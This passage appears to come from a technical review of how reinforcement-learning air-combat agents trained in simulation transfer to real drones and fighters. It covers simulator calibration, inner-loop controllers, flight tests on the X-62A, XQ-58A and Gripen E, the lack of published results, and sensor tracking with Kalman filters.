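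### Calibration against flight data

Another remedy is to correct the simulator using recordings of real flights. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Swift, a drone that won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. Their procedure for the dynamics was:

1. Train a policy in the ordinary simulator.
2. Fly it around the real track for about 50 seconds, with a motion-capture system supplying its position.
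3. Compare the drone's actual acceleration with the simulator's prediction at 800 to 1,000 recorded moments.
4. Correct the simulator by looking up, at each step, the five recorded moments most similar to the present one and applying their prediction errors.
5. Continue training in the corrected simulator, for a fifth as many steps as the original training.

They corrected the simulated sensors separately. Repeating the whole procedure brought almost no further improvement.

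In simulated tests with more accurate aerodynamics, the calibrated policy completed the track, but a policy trained with domain randomisation could not finish a lap. This does not prove that calibration is better in general, because the calibrated policy had data from the test conditions, an advantage that Swift's developers acknowledge was not entirely fair. Ferede and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome also depends on how the randomisation ranges are chosen.

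Calibration assumes that later flights will resemble the recorded ones. This is reasonable for a racing drone that repeats the same 75-metre lap, so 50 seconds is enough to record most of what it will do. A fighter in a dogfight passes through many more combinations of speed, altitude and angle of attack, and the most violent manoeuvres, where models are often least accurate, are also the riskiest to record. Someone also has to collect the data, either by flying the uncorrected policy first or in some other way. Van Hamersveld and colleagues, for example, estimated their interceptor's aerodynamic coefficients from three dedicated flights before training.

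### Simulators that become more faithful

Developers can also train a policy in a series of simulators, each closer to the real aircraft, as Greco did. The policy learns the basics in faster, simpler simulators and needs the slower, more detailed one only for the later stages. This approach assumes that behavior learned early remains useful and that the last simulator includes whatever will matter in flight.

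More detailed simulators take more computing time. For their 2022 comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues had a quadcopter simulator that modelled the airflow over the propeller blades and was fitted to real flight data. It was too slow for training, so they used it only to test finished policies.

Search describes a build-up for the modified F-16 used in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, from software simulation to hardware-in-the-loop simulation and then to live flight. In the hardware-in-the-loop stage, the aircraft's real computers control a simulated aircraft. This can expose timing errors, and differences between processors like the one Pope and colleagues found, while a crash is still harmless. The process involved dozens of organisations and months of planning. One team prepared a new kind of algorithm for flight in six months, but Search reports that preparation can take years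 and that teams often give up exploring alternatives to meet the schedule.

### Leaving fast control to an inner-loop controller

An inner-loop controller reduces how much the policy depends on the aircraft's exact dynamics. If a policy sets the ailerons directly and they are 30% less effective than in training, the aircraft rolls 30% more slowly. If the policy instead commands a roll rate, the controller measures the shortfall and applies more aileron. The aircraft may take slightly longer to respond, but it ends up close to the commanded rate.

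Kaufmann and colleagues compared three levels of command in quadcopters that had to follow set trajectories. The table gives the average distance from the intended position on the fastest simulated trajectory, and on a real racing trajectory:

| What the policy commands | Simulator matches training | More faithful simulator, with 20 ms delay | Real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust of each rotor | 9 cm | Crashed | Not flown |
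| Total thrust and rotation rates | 12 cm | 15 cm | 53 cm |
| Velocity | 198 cm | 177 cm | 201 cm |

Direct rotor control was the most accurate when the simulator modelled the drone correctly, but it failed when the model had errors. It was also so sensitive to delay that the team did not fly it on the real drone. Policies that commanded velocity transferred with little change, but they were inaccurate everywhere because they couldn't make full use of the drone's agility. Commanding thrust and rotation rates was a good compromise, though a conventional controller was more accurate in real flight, with an error of 20 centimetres.

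The policies that crashed in the more faithful simulator had trained with domain randomisation of mass, inertia, gravity and drag, but the published ranges do not include delay. Ferede and colleagues' policies, which controlled the motors directly, flew well. Their training varied the motor lag, and their network ran on the drone itself, 1,000 times a second, without a radio link. Direct control can therefore transfer when the delay is short and the training covers the modelling errors that matter.

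The F-16's flight control system already acts as an inner-loop controller. The aircraft's designers made the airframe unstable to improve manoeuvrability, so the system constantly adjusts the control surfaces. Pilots' stick movements go to this system instead of moving the surfaces directly. In DARPA's flight tests, the agents likewise controlled the stick, rudder and throttle.

This approach requires someone to build and tune a good controller for each aircraft. The controller also limits what the policy can do, and the policy's commands must mean roughly the same thing on each aircraft.

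### Swapping the aircraft in BVR Sim

Sun and Tan tested how much the controller matters in simulated missile combat, in results published in August 2026. Their policies' requests for heading, altitude and speed go through the controller, and the simulator calculates the resulting flight in steps of at most 0.02 seconds. They trained one policy only on the F-16 and another on five aircraft, then froze both and flew them on all five. In one condition each aircraft used a controller tuned for it. In the other, every aircraft used the F-16's controller settings. The win rates were:

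| Policy and controller | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 policy, each aircraft's own controller | 52.8% | 47.4% | 22.0% | 80.1% | 32.5% |
| F-16 policy, F-16 controller | 53.1% | 24.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Five-aircraft policy, each aircraft's own controller | 65.9% | 52.9% | 33.5% | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 31.9% | 3.8% | 11.4% | 44.3% | 8.8% |

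On the four aircraft it had never flown, the F-16 policy won an average of 45.5% of engagements when each aircraft used its own controller and 13.2% when it used the F-16's controller. Each figure in the table comes from 960 engagements, so chance could shift it by about three percentage points either way. For the F-16 itself, both conditions used the same settings, and the two results differ by 0.3 points.

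Training on all five aircraft raised the average for the four aircraft other than the F-16 from 45.5% to 52.7%, a gain of 7 points, while using the right controllers added 32. The five-aircraft policy still needed the right controllers, since with the F-16's settings it won less than 1% of its engagements in the F/A-18 and the F-22.

The win rates behind this average vary widely between aircraft. The F-16 policy won more often in the F-22 than in the F-16, where it trained, probably because the simulated F-22 is a better aircraft; the hand-written rules also did best in it. The policy won only 22% of its fights in the F/A-18. The results do not measure the effect of dynamics alone, because the simulator can also give each type of aircraft its own radar.

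With the wrong controller, the F-22 won none of its 960 engagements. It may have flown too badly for tactics to matter much, or it may have flown adequately but turned too late. The win rate can't distinguish these cases. Sun and Tan recovered only aggregate results, so nobody can check the individual engagements or estimate how much the results would vary between training runs. The only opponent was a scripted program that followed fixed rules.

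The most important limitation is that the experiment tested transfer only from one simulated aircraft to others. All five aircraft were JSBSim models, and each controller was tuned for the model it flew in the test. A real aircraft would differ from its model in ways that nobody had tuned the controller for. The experiment is good evidence that tactical commands can remain useful across different aircraft when each has a suitable controller, but it provides no estimate of how often the policy would win in a real F-15.

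### A real pursuer and a virtual evader

Gavin and colleagues' quadcopter pursuit policy, which caught a virtual evader seven times in 28 seconds, transferred from simulation to a real aircraft. A ground computer ran the policy using motion-capture positions and sent commands to the drone by radio 100 times a second.

Gavin and colleagues' policy worked on real drones without domain randomisation, while Ferede and colleagues' unrandomised policies failed. Gavin and colleagues had fitted their simulator to real flight data and included motor speeds and transmission delays. Their policy also commanded thrust and rotation rates, leaving an inner-loop controller to run the motors. Swift used the same kind of commands, also without randomised dynamics. The projects used different drones and tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a well-fitted simulator and an inner-loop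 controller can reduce the need for randomisation.

To measure the dynamics gap, Gavin and colleagues compared the drone's recorded state at each step with the state the simulator had predicted from the previous step. In one step of a hundredth of a second, the typical horizontal error was 9 millimetres in position and 0.07 metres per second in velocity. That velocity error would move the drone less than a millimetre in one step, so most of the position error probably has another cause, such as measurement timing. At 5 metres per second, a timing error of 2 milliseconds would produce a position error of 10 millimetres. Because each prediction started from the measured state, these errors do not measure how far the simulator would have drifted over a whole chase.

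The real drone made seven catches in 28 seconds, or one every 4 seconds. In simulation, in an arena of the same size, the average time to a catch was 3.8 seconds, counting failures as 10 seconds, so the real drone was about as fast as the simulated one. The absence of crashes is less informative, because the simulated pursuer crashed in about 15% of episodes, and at that rate it would still complete seven in a row without crashing about a third of the time.

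Gavin and colleagues warn that their policies remain sensitive to errors in mass, inertia and motor limits, and recommend adding domain randomisation. The virtual evader always followed its simulated dynamics exactly, so any mismatch between simulated and real dynamics affected only the pursuer.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to fighters. Search argues that conclusions drawn from drone simulations would probably be invalid for high-performance aircraft because of differences in speed and manoeuvrability. The specific numbers, such as 10% randomisation or 50 seconds of flight data, are unlikely to apply to fighters. Delay and feedback affect any aircraft under automatic control, but the size of their effects has to be measured on each aircraft.

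## What full-size aircraft tests have shown

From December 2022 to November 2026, developers in the United States and Sweden had combat agents fly full-size military aircraft. The aircraft flew in every test below, but much of the fight was often simulated in software.

The tests used four kinds of aircraft. The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The XQ-58A Valkyrie is an uncrewed jet, and the Gripen E is the latest fighter from the Swedish manufacturer Saab. The VENOM aircraft are standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. "Not stated" means the published accounts do not include the detail.

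| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | Data about the opponent | Weapon | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution, December 2022 | Real X-62A | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Agents controlled the jet, with "some differences" from simulation |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, 25 July 2023 | Real XQ-58A | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Three-hour flight, mainly basic flying and navigation |
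| Air Force Research Laboratory, 22 August 2023 | Real XQ-58A | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Described as successful, no scores |
| Air Combat Evolution, September 2023 | Real X-62A | Real crewed F-16 | Not stated | Simulated | Dogfights without a safety takeover, no scores |
| Helsing and Saab, first two flights, from 28 May 2025 | Real Gripen E | Accounts differ | Not stated | Simulated | Agent controlled the jet, no scores |
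| Helsing and Saab, 3 June 2025 | Real Gripen E | Real crewed Gripen D | Real sensors and an early-warning aircraft | Simulated | Agent manoeuvred and told the pilot when to fire, no scores |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Real X-62A | Simulated missile | Simulated | Simulated | Mostly the expected manoeuvres, no survival rate |
| VENOM, July 2026 | Real F-16 | None reported | Not stated | None reported | Agent controlled the jet |
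| Saab's own agent, announced November 2026 | Real Gripen E | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Agent controlled the jet in long-range scenarios, no scores |

### Dogfights with the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution, the DARPA programme that ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, had planned to test its agents on small aircraft before moving to a fighter. The X-62A let it skip that stage, which saved a year or more according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

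In early December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory loaded their agents into the jet and flew it for several days. The agents fought simulated adversaries from a range of starting conditions, with a safety pilot on board. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results, which he said were to be expected. DARPA did not describe the differences, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from the aircraft's dynamics, from timing or from something else.

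The X-62A may have made the transfer easier than an ordinary fighter would have, because engineers can program its flight controls to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the jet, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said that agents command it as they would its simulated model. The agents therefore used a familiar interface, with conventional software between them and the control surfaces.

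By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 flights for the programme over three test periods. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

In the last of these tests, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, as seems likely, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. An official in a DARPA video, quoted by The War Zone, said that the agents had not broken any training rules.

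Neither DARPA nor the Air Force published who won. The flights continued into 2024. In May of that year, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. That flight produced no published measurements. The same aircraft later used infrared data to intercept a real T-38 trainer, according to Ryan (2026) in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*.

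### A limit on closing speed

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, written by one of the company's machine learning engineers, gives the most specific published account of a tactic going wrong in these flights. It describes agents that trained by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against a league of increasingly capable opponents. To qualify for live flight, an agent was expected to kill its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. The company also checked how smoothly the agent moved the controls and how accurately it used the gun.

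In early test flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, which made the engagements difficult to fly. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety at later test events.

Shield AI has not published the rule, but basic mechanics explain why distance matters. Suppose the attacker can reduce its closing speed by *a* feet per second every second, and must stop closing before it is *d*₀ feet from the target. At distance *d*, its closing speed *v* must then satisfy

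v ≤ √(2a(d − d₀)).

With the illustrative values *a* = 10 and *d*₀ = 1,000, the limit is 200 feet per second at 3,000 feet, 141 at 2,000 feet and 100 at 1,500 feet. An attacker that exceeds the limit must turn away, or it will come closer than *d*₀.

A slower approach also makes aiming easier. The line-of-sight rate doubles as the distance halves, so an attacker closing from 2,000 feet to 1,000 at 300 feet per second has 3.3 seconds to double its turn rate. At 100 feet per second, it has ten seconds to do so and more time to fire.

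PHANG-MAN's control-zone policy had learned with a milder version of the same idea, a reward for closing in that shrank as the distance fell.

The agent's aggressive approach may have come from a dynamics gap, if the real jet slowed down less readily than the simulated one. Or the jet may have responded as expected and the agent was doing what its reward encouraged, in which case the reward had left out something that pilots cared about. The reward seems to have been at least part of the problem, because the engineers changed what the agent was trained to do and do not mention correcting the flight model.

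Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which developed the agent Falco, in 2021. The company has not said whether the agent on the X-62A was based on Falco, or how that agent's reward treated distance, so it is unclear whether the aggressive approach came from Falco.

The account is believable, partly because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own agent. The claimed improvement is harder to assess because Shield AI gives no hit rates or closing speeds from before and after the change. The programme also revised its agents almost daily, so other changes may have helped.

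### An uncrewed jet against simulated opponents

The Air Force Research Laboratory took part in the X-62A test event of December 2022 but has published little about its own agents' flights there. In a press release quoted in The Blaze's *AI-piloted jet completes successful test flight*, it later said that X-62A sorties, ground tests with the XQ-58A's hardware and millions of hours of simulation had helped prepare the agents for the XQ-58A.

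The agents first flew the XQ-58A on 25 July 2023, in a three-hour flight near Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* emphasises a safety framework with several layers, which an uncrewed jet needs because nobody on board can take over.

On 22 August the tests moved on to air combat. King reports in *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* that neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning flew the aircraft against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and simulated mission systems. Mission systems normally include sensors such as radar.

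Because the opponent and the sensor data remained in software, any difference from the simulated fights would come mainly from the aircraft, its computers and the weather. Comparing the flights with the same engagements in the simulator would therefore have been a good test of this kind of transfer. The laboratory has not published such a comparison, and King gives no engagement results. The flights show that a learned agent could control a second, quite different aircraft, but not how closely it reproduced its simulated performance.

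### The Gripen E beyond visual range

The flights in Sweden tested missile combat instead of dogfights. Helsing, a German defence company, trained an agent called Centaur by self-play, and Saab installed it in a Gripen E. According to Helsing (2025), the project went from conception to first flights in less than six months. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Saab (2025) reports three flights, the first on 28 May, during which the Gripen E handed control to Centaur. Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two took place "via a simulator". Both accounts could be right if a real Gripen E flew against a simulated opponent, but neither says this explicitly.

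The third flight, on 3 June, is better documented. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E against a crewed Gripen D, an older model, in a series of long-range scenarios and told the Gripen E's pilot when to fire. The Gripen E tracked the opponent with its own sensors, and The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that an airborne early-warning aircraft also gave both sides targeting data. The missiles were simulated.

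The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some scenarios switched off the data from the command system. These are sensible tests of robustness. For example, repeating a scenario with and without that data can show how far the agent depends on it. But the companies have not published how Centaur's performance changed in these tests.

Helsing describes Centaur as already having "human-level capabilities to control aircraft during high complexity missions". Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with Centaur, told The War Zone that a pilot could no longer assume he would beat an opponent supported by AI. Wandt has relevant experience, but he was giving his impression rather than reporting a score.

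A published score would still have depended on the simulated missile, even though the aircraft and sensors were real. In Toubman's missile model, eight extra kilometres of flight could cut the chance of a kill from 90% to 10%. If a real missile's effective range were that much shorter than the model's, a launch counted as a likely kill could be a likely miss.

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also flown its own agent on the Gripen E. Airforce Technology reports that the agent learned in simulation and then controlled the aircraft in scenarios beyond visual range. Saab has not said how many flights it made, whether the opponent was real, or how the agent performed. It is unclear whether the agent that flew was trained by reinforcement learning, because Dagens PS's *Saab* describes a family of agents that use different techniques.

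Dagens PS's *Därför satsar Saab på AI i Gripen* reports that Peter Nilsson, who heads advanced programmes at Saab, called flying the agents a success and said the harder question was how to turn that success into a reliable capability. He also said that an hour of simulation on the company's new computing system could generate data equivalent to a billion hours of human flying. Helsing similarly promotes Centaur's ability to gain decades of virtual experience in a day. More practice can make an agent better at the simulated fight, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator's drag or missile range. Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use within months, which may produce more measurable results.

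### Have Remy

Lockheed Martin built PHANG-MAN for the AlphaDogfight Trials, but its agents did not take direct control of the X-62A until 2025, in a project with Test Pilot School students called Have Remy. The project used missile evasion to test a method of training agents in simulation and moving them to a real jet.

Aerospace America, which interviewed several participants, reported that Lockheed Martin first trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised dynamics. The best agents advanced to medium- and then high-fidelity simulators. Before the flights, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air.

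At least five agents then flew, in about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. Each trial followed the same steps:

1. The two-person crew took off manually, with the agents on a tablet connected to the jet.
2. They selected an agent and a scenario, and pressed "go".
3. The agent flew the jet in response to a simulated missile.
4. The trial ended when the agent evaded the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.
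5. The crew took control again, and either set up another trial or landed.

This procedure allows many trials in one flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, which would average roughly 17 per flight.

Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly did what the team expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Sometimes they made moves he did not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. First Lieutenant James Wang recalled one case in which the agent turned left by banking right and pushing the stick forward, where a pilot would bank left and pull back. The crew floated out of their seats under negative g as the jet turned left and then dived.

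Such a turn could be useful because it can begin sooner than one made by pulling the stick. Pulling moves the nose towards the top of the aircraft, and pushing moves it towards the belly. When a jet is banked 45 degrees to the right, its belly faces down and to the left, so a push takes it left and into a dive. To go the same way by pulling, it would first have to roll until it was banked 135 degrees to the left. However, a fighter can't turn nearly as hard by pushing, and pilots seldom do it because people tolerate negative g badly. Negative g causes an agent no discomfort, so it may learn to push where a pilot would not, unless its reward includes a penalty for negative g or its controls rule it out. This is only a possible explanation, because Lockheed Martin has not published the reward.

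The turn may have transferred accurately even though it felt odd, because the agent could have made the same turn in the simulator. If the agent had turned normally there, something changed in flight. Aerospace America does not report which happened.

The participants wanted to know whether the method had prepared the agents for the move from simulation to flight, and they agreed that it had. Lockheed Martin likewise describes the transfer as "robust". The participants stressed that they were not judging whether the agents avoided every missile, since some scenarios made escape impossible.

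This is a reasonable standard for a project about training methods, but survival rates could also have helped measure transfer. If an agent survived 60% of a set of scenarios in the simulator and about 60% of the same set in flight, that would support the claim that its tactics transfer, even if nobody could have survived the rest. With 100 trials, chance alone could move the observed rate by about ten percentage points either way, so only a large drop would be detectable.

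The project produced tools for comparing simulation and flight more directly. The students gave feedback on software that monitors how well an agent's performance in flight matches its performance in simulation, and Lockheed Martin's engineers could recreate behaviour from real flights in the simulator. The size of the remaining error would be more informative than the word "robust", but the company has not published it.

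### The case that transfer has been shown

Machine learning had previously been barred from flight-critical systems because of its risks. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that seeing Air Combat Evolution only as a dogfighting project misses the point, because dogfighting was the problem they had to solve to start testing learned agents in the air. Judged by that aim, the people running these programmes have a good case. The important result is that the agents flew a real fighter close to another crewed aircraft without the safety pilots needing to intervene.

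The results also come from several developers and aircraft. Four developers flew agents on the X-62A in the first month, and others later flew on the XQ-58A and the Gripen E. If learned control depended on an accidental feature of one simulator, it would probably not have worked for so many teams.

In July 2026, an AI agent took control of a standard F-16 fitted with the VENOM kit. DARPA (2026) explains that the kit connects an agent to the jet's flight controls and mission systems without changing its core software, and that the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Test crews had begun flying the modified aircraft in June to check that everything worked safely, according to the U.S. Air Force. The July flights are useful evidence that agents can control jets without the special flight computers of the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind research aircraft. However, DARPA does not say how the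 agent was trained, and it reports no combat.

Supporters can also point to how quickly engineers can correct the agents. Shield AI's engineers revised agents between sorties, and Lockheed Martin says its engineers could develop, debug and test an update in hours. Imperfect transfer in a first version matters less if the team can find and fix the fault by the next day.

Together these flights are strong evidence that policies trained in simulation can control a full-size combat aircraft. They are weaker evidence that the tactics transfer, because the programmes have published almost nothing about how often their tactics worked against an opponent.

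### Missing results and the effect of safety rules

None of the programmes has published how many engagements its agent fought or won. Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, came closest when he told The War Zone in 2024 that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive wins. The X-62A's 21 flights could not have included that many engagements, so the figure almost certainly comes from simulation.

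The safety record also has limits. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, a record without a takeover would be compatible with pilots having to intervene on as many as 13% of flights in the long run. Only some of the flights included dogfights, so the true rate is even more uncertain. The agents also had built-in "safety trips" to keep them within an allowed range of flight and prevent collisions. Nobody has published how often these activated, so it is unclear whether the learned policy followed the rules by itself or software repeatedly stopped it from breaking them.

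The separation rules kept some tactics out of the tests. According to Shield AI's account, an engagement could be stopped if an aircraft descended below 10,000 feet or if the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, Heron's agent had kept attacking at distances well under 1,000 feet.

The live dogfights don't show whether Heron's head-on attack would work in real flight. The closest reported distance was 2,000 feet. Under the contest's scoring formula, an attacker that holds perfect aim from 3,000 feet down to 2,000 does only 16% of the damage it would do by continuing to 500 feet. If the Air Force's usual ban on frontal gun attacks also applied to the X-62A, an agent that followed the training rules could not have used Heron's attack at all.

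Frequent revisions also make the record harder to interpret. An average of almost 5,000 lines of code changed per flight, so the 21 flights can't be treated as 21 tests of the same agent. A policy that flew well on the last day of testing had benefited from the problems that earlier versions encountered. Engineers normally improve aircraft this way, but the results don't show whether a policy will work the first time in an unfamiliar situation. A fairer test would freeze one version, fly it repeatedly from prearranged starting positions, and report every result, including the engagements that the safety pilot stopped. The crewed opponents would also need enough practice against that version to look for its weaknesses.

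Most of the available accounts come from organisations with an interest in the outcome. Shield AI, Helsing, Saab and Lockheed Martin sell the technology, and DARPA and the Air Force run the programmes that paid for much of it. The Air Force participants who spoke to Aerospace America did not work for the contractor, but they were describing their own project. The accounts may still be true, and the details less favourable to the agents, such as the overly fast approaches and the differences from simulation, are probably the most reliable. General claims of superhuman or human-level ability deserve less weight without supporting data.

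A successful test is also not enough for an agent to be allowed to fly without a safety pilot. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning agents for flight-critical systems. He said this was because the agents are difficult to understand and verify.

### What DARPA's next programme has published

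Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that follows Air Combat Evolution, focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022), the original request for proposals asked for better modelling and simulation, and for better agents that would work with sensors, electronic warfare and weapons in realistic, changing conditions. Trimble's *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* identifies EpiSci and PhysicsAI as the first confirmed contractors. According to DARPA's *AIR*, agents will fly first on crewed F-16s and then on an uncrewed combat aircraft.

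That last step would be a demanding test of transfer, because the aircraft would change and the safety pilot would no longer be on board. Testing several aircraft together would also show whether teamwork learned in simulation still works with real communication delays and uncertainty about where each aircraft is.

The public record since July 2026 consists of plans, and no engagement results from AIR appear to have been published since the first VENOM flights. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, the new programme manager, said the VENOM flights would progress from single aircraft to groups. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step.

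A separate Air Force programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, is developing drones to fly alongside crewed fighters and has already flown them in groups. Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had flown several of the drones in formation and carried out cooperative tactics beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* dates the flight to 26 October 2026 and notes that the company did not disclose the number or type of aircraft. It is unclear from either report whether reinforcement learning produced the tactics. Hivemind combines several techniques, so without more information the flight can't be counted as a transfer of learned teamwork to real aircraft.

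When Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, announced the VENOM flights, he told DARPA that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat agents will perform, and how far people can trust them, in the confusion of modern warfare.

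## Transfer from perfect information to real sensors

The AlphaDogfight simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity and attitude at every step. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information among the features they wanted to add before moving to real aircraft. A real fighter has to use radar, infrared or camera data to estimate where its opponent is, and that data can be late, incomplete or wrong. An agent relying on it can lose a fight even if the aircraft flies exactly as it did in simulation.

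### The value of exact information

DeMay and colleagues, who organised the contest, list perfect information as one of its unrealistic features. According to Aviation Week, having this information let Heron Systems' agent, Falco, exploit its precise control of the aircraft. Justin Mock, a Weapons School graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called Falco's aim superhuman but cautioned that nobody has perfect information in real combat, Aviation Today reported.

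Falco's human opponent could also see the other aircraft's range, closing speed and orientation in his headset, along with an enlarged outline of the aircraft. DeMay and colleagues intended this display to match what the agent received. But an agent can use exact numbers directly in every decision, while a pilot has to read them from a display during a fight.

A simple model shows how much a one-degree gun depends on good data. Suppose an agent points its nose perfectly at the place where it estimates its opponent to be, but the estimate is off by a random angle with a standard deviation of σ degrees, both horizontally and vertically. The nose is then within one degree of the opponent for a share of the time equal to

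1 − e^(−1/(2σ²)).

An agent that aims at its target's measured position would have the target inside the gun's cone 86% of the time with a sensor error of half a degree, 39% with one degree and 12% with two. Falco gained its lead over Lockheed Martin's agent in the fractions of a second when the other aircraft's nose drifted out of the cone. Sensor errors of a degree or more would probably have hidden much of that difference in skill.

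The same position error also matters more at close range. One degree spans 35 feet at 2,000 feet, but only 9 feet at 500 feet, where the contest's gun did the most damage.

Delay affects some tactics more than others. In the earlier example of a target 2,000 feet away, the line of sight rotated at about 23 degrees per second from the side and about 4 degrees per second from ten degrees off the tail. Data 60 milliseconds old would put the target's direction off by 1.4 degrees from the side, enough to miss, but by a quarter of a degree from near the tail. A reward for getting behind the opponent, like the one for PHANG-MAN's control-zone policy, therefore favours positions where late data do less harm.

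The line of sight also stays steady in a head-on attack, but the pass lasts only about 1.6 seconds, so losing track of the target for half a second would waste nearly a third of it. No published test appears to show how Falco or PHANG-MAN would have performed with noisy or interrupted data.

### Turning detections into an estimate

A camera or infrared sensor sees only part of the sky. If it is fixed to the airframe, the aircraft must keep turning towards the target to hold it in view. Even when the target is in view, the detection software misses it in some images and sometimes mistakes a bird or a cloud for it. Processing an image also takes time. If the aircraft has turned in the meantime, combining the old image with the aircraft's new attitude gives the wrong direction to the target.

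A single camera measures direction much better than distance. If the target's real size is known, software can calculate the distance from its apparent size, since an aircraft that looks half as wide is twice as far away. But a drone's wings also look narrower from an angle, which makes the drone seem farther away than it is. Small measurement errors matter most for distant targets because they span fewer pixels. If a target is 20 pixels wide and the software measures 18, the estimated distance is 11% too long.

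Engineers commonly use a Kalman filter to combine such measurements. The filter predicts where the target should be from its previous position and motion, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. For a single quantity, such as distance,

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = P/(P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, so the filter gives more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose it predicts a distance of 100 metres with a standard deviation of 10, and the camera measures 120 metres with a standard deviation of 20. K is then 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 104 metres. When the camera detects nothing, the filter uses its prediction alone, and the uncertainty of the estimate grows.

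A tracking filter keeps estimating the target's position when the target is briefly out of sight, so the policy still receives continuous input. But a basic filter doesn't check whether each detection comes from the target, so several false detections in a row can produce a smooth, plausible track of something else.

Bad estimates are a particular problem for a trained policy. A neural network produces an output for any input, but training does nothing to make that output sensible when, for example, the estimated distance is far longer than any used in training. Pure pursuit needs only the target's direction, so an absurd distance estimate doesn't affect it.

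### Rewarding a centred view

The October 2026 study by van Hamersveld and colleagues is unusually useful because it links a published reward to both simulated behaviour and real flights. Its policy controls a small fixed-wing interceptor drone with a camera in its nose. The policy was rewarded for approaching and intercepting the target, keeping it in view, and flying smoothly without stalling.

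The reward for keeping the target in view was highest when the target was in the centre of the image. The camera points along the nose, so a centred target means a track angle close to zero. An aircraft that always points at a moving target follows a curve and tends to end up behind it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues say the reward encouraged tail chases like those of pure pursuit.

A more direct route requires aiming ahead of the target. If the target flies at right angles to the line of sight at half the pursuer's speed, the pursuer has to point 30 degrees ahead to reach it on a straight course. The target then appears far from the centre of the image and may be out of view. A reward that was meant to help the camera therefore also influenced the drone's tactics.

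PHANG-MAN's shooters also earned reward for a small track angle, yet they attacked from every direction, including head-on. The interceptor probably preferred to approach from behind because it had to come within a few metres of its target and was penalised for losing sight of it, whereas a shooter could do damage during a brief head-on pass. The interceptor's training also consisted mainly of approaches from behind, which could have produced the same preference. The study has no experiment that separates the effect of this training from the effect of the reward.

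The reward also had to balance speed against keeping the target in view. Intercepting the target sooner earned a larger bonus, and every policy the team trained went to full throttle at the start. After the team cut the bonus for speed and raised the reward for keeping the target in view, the policy began to reduce throttle when it had lost the target for a long time.

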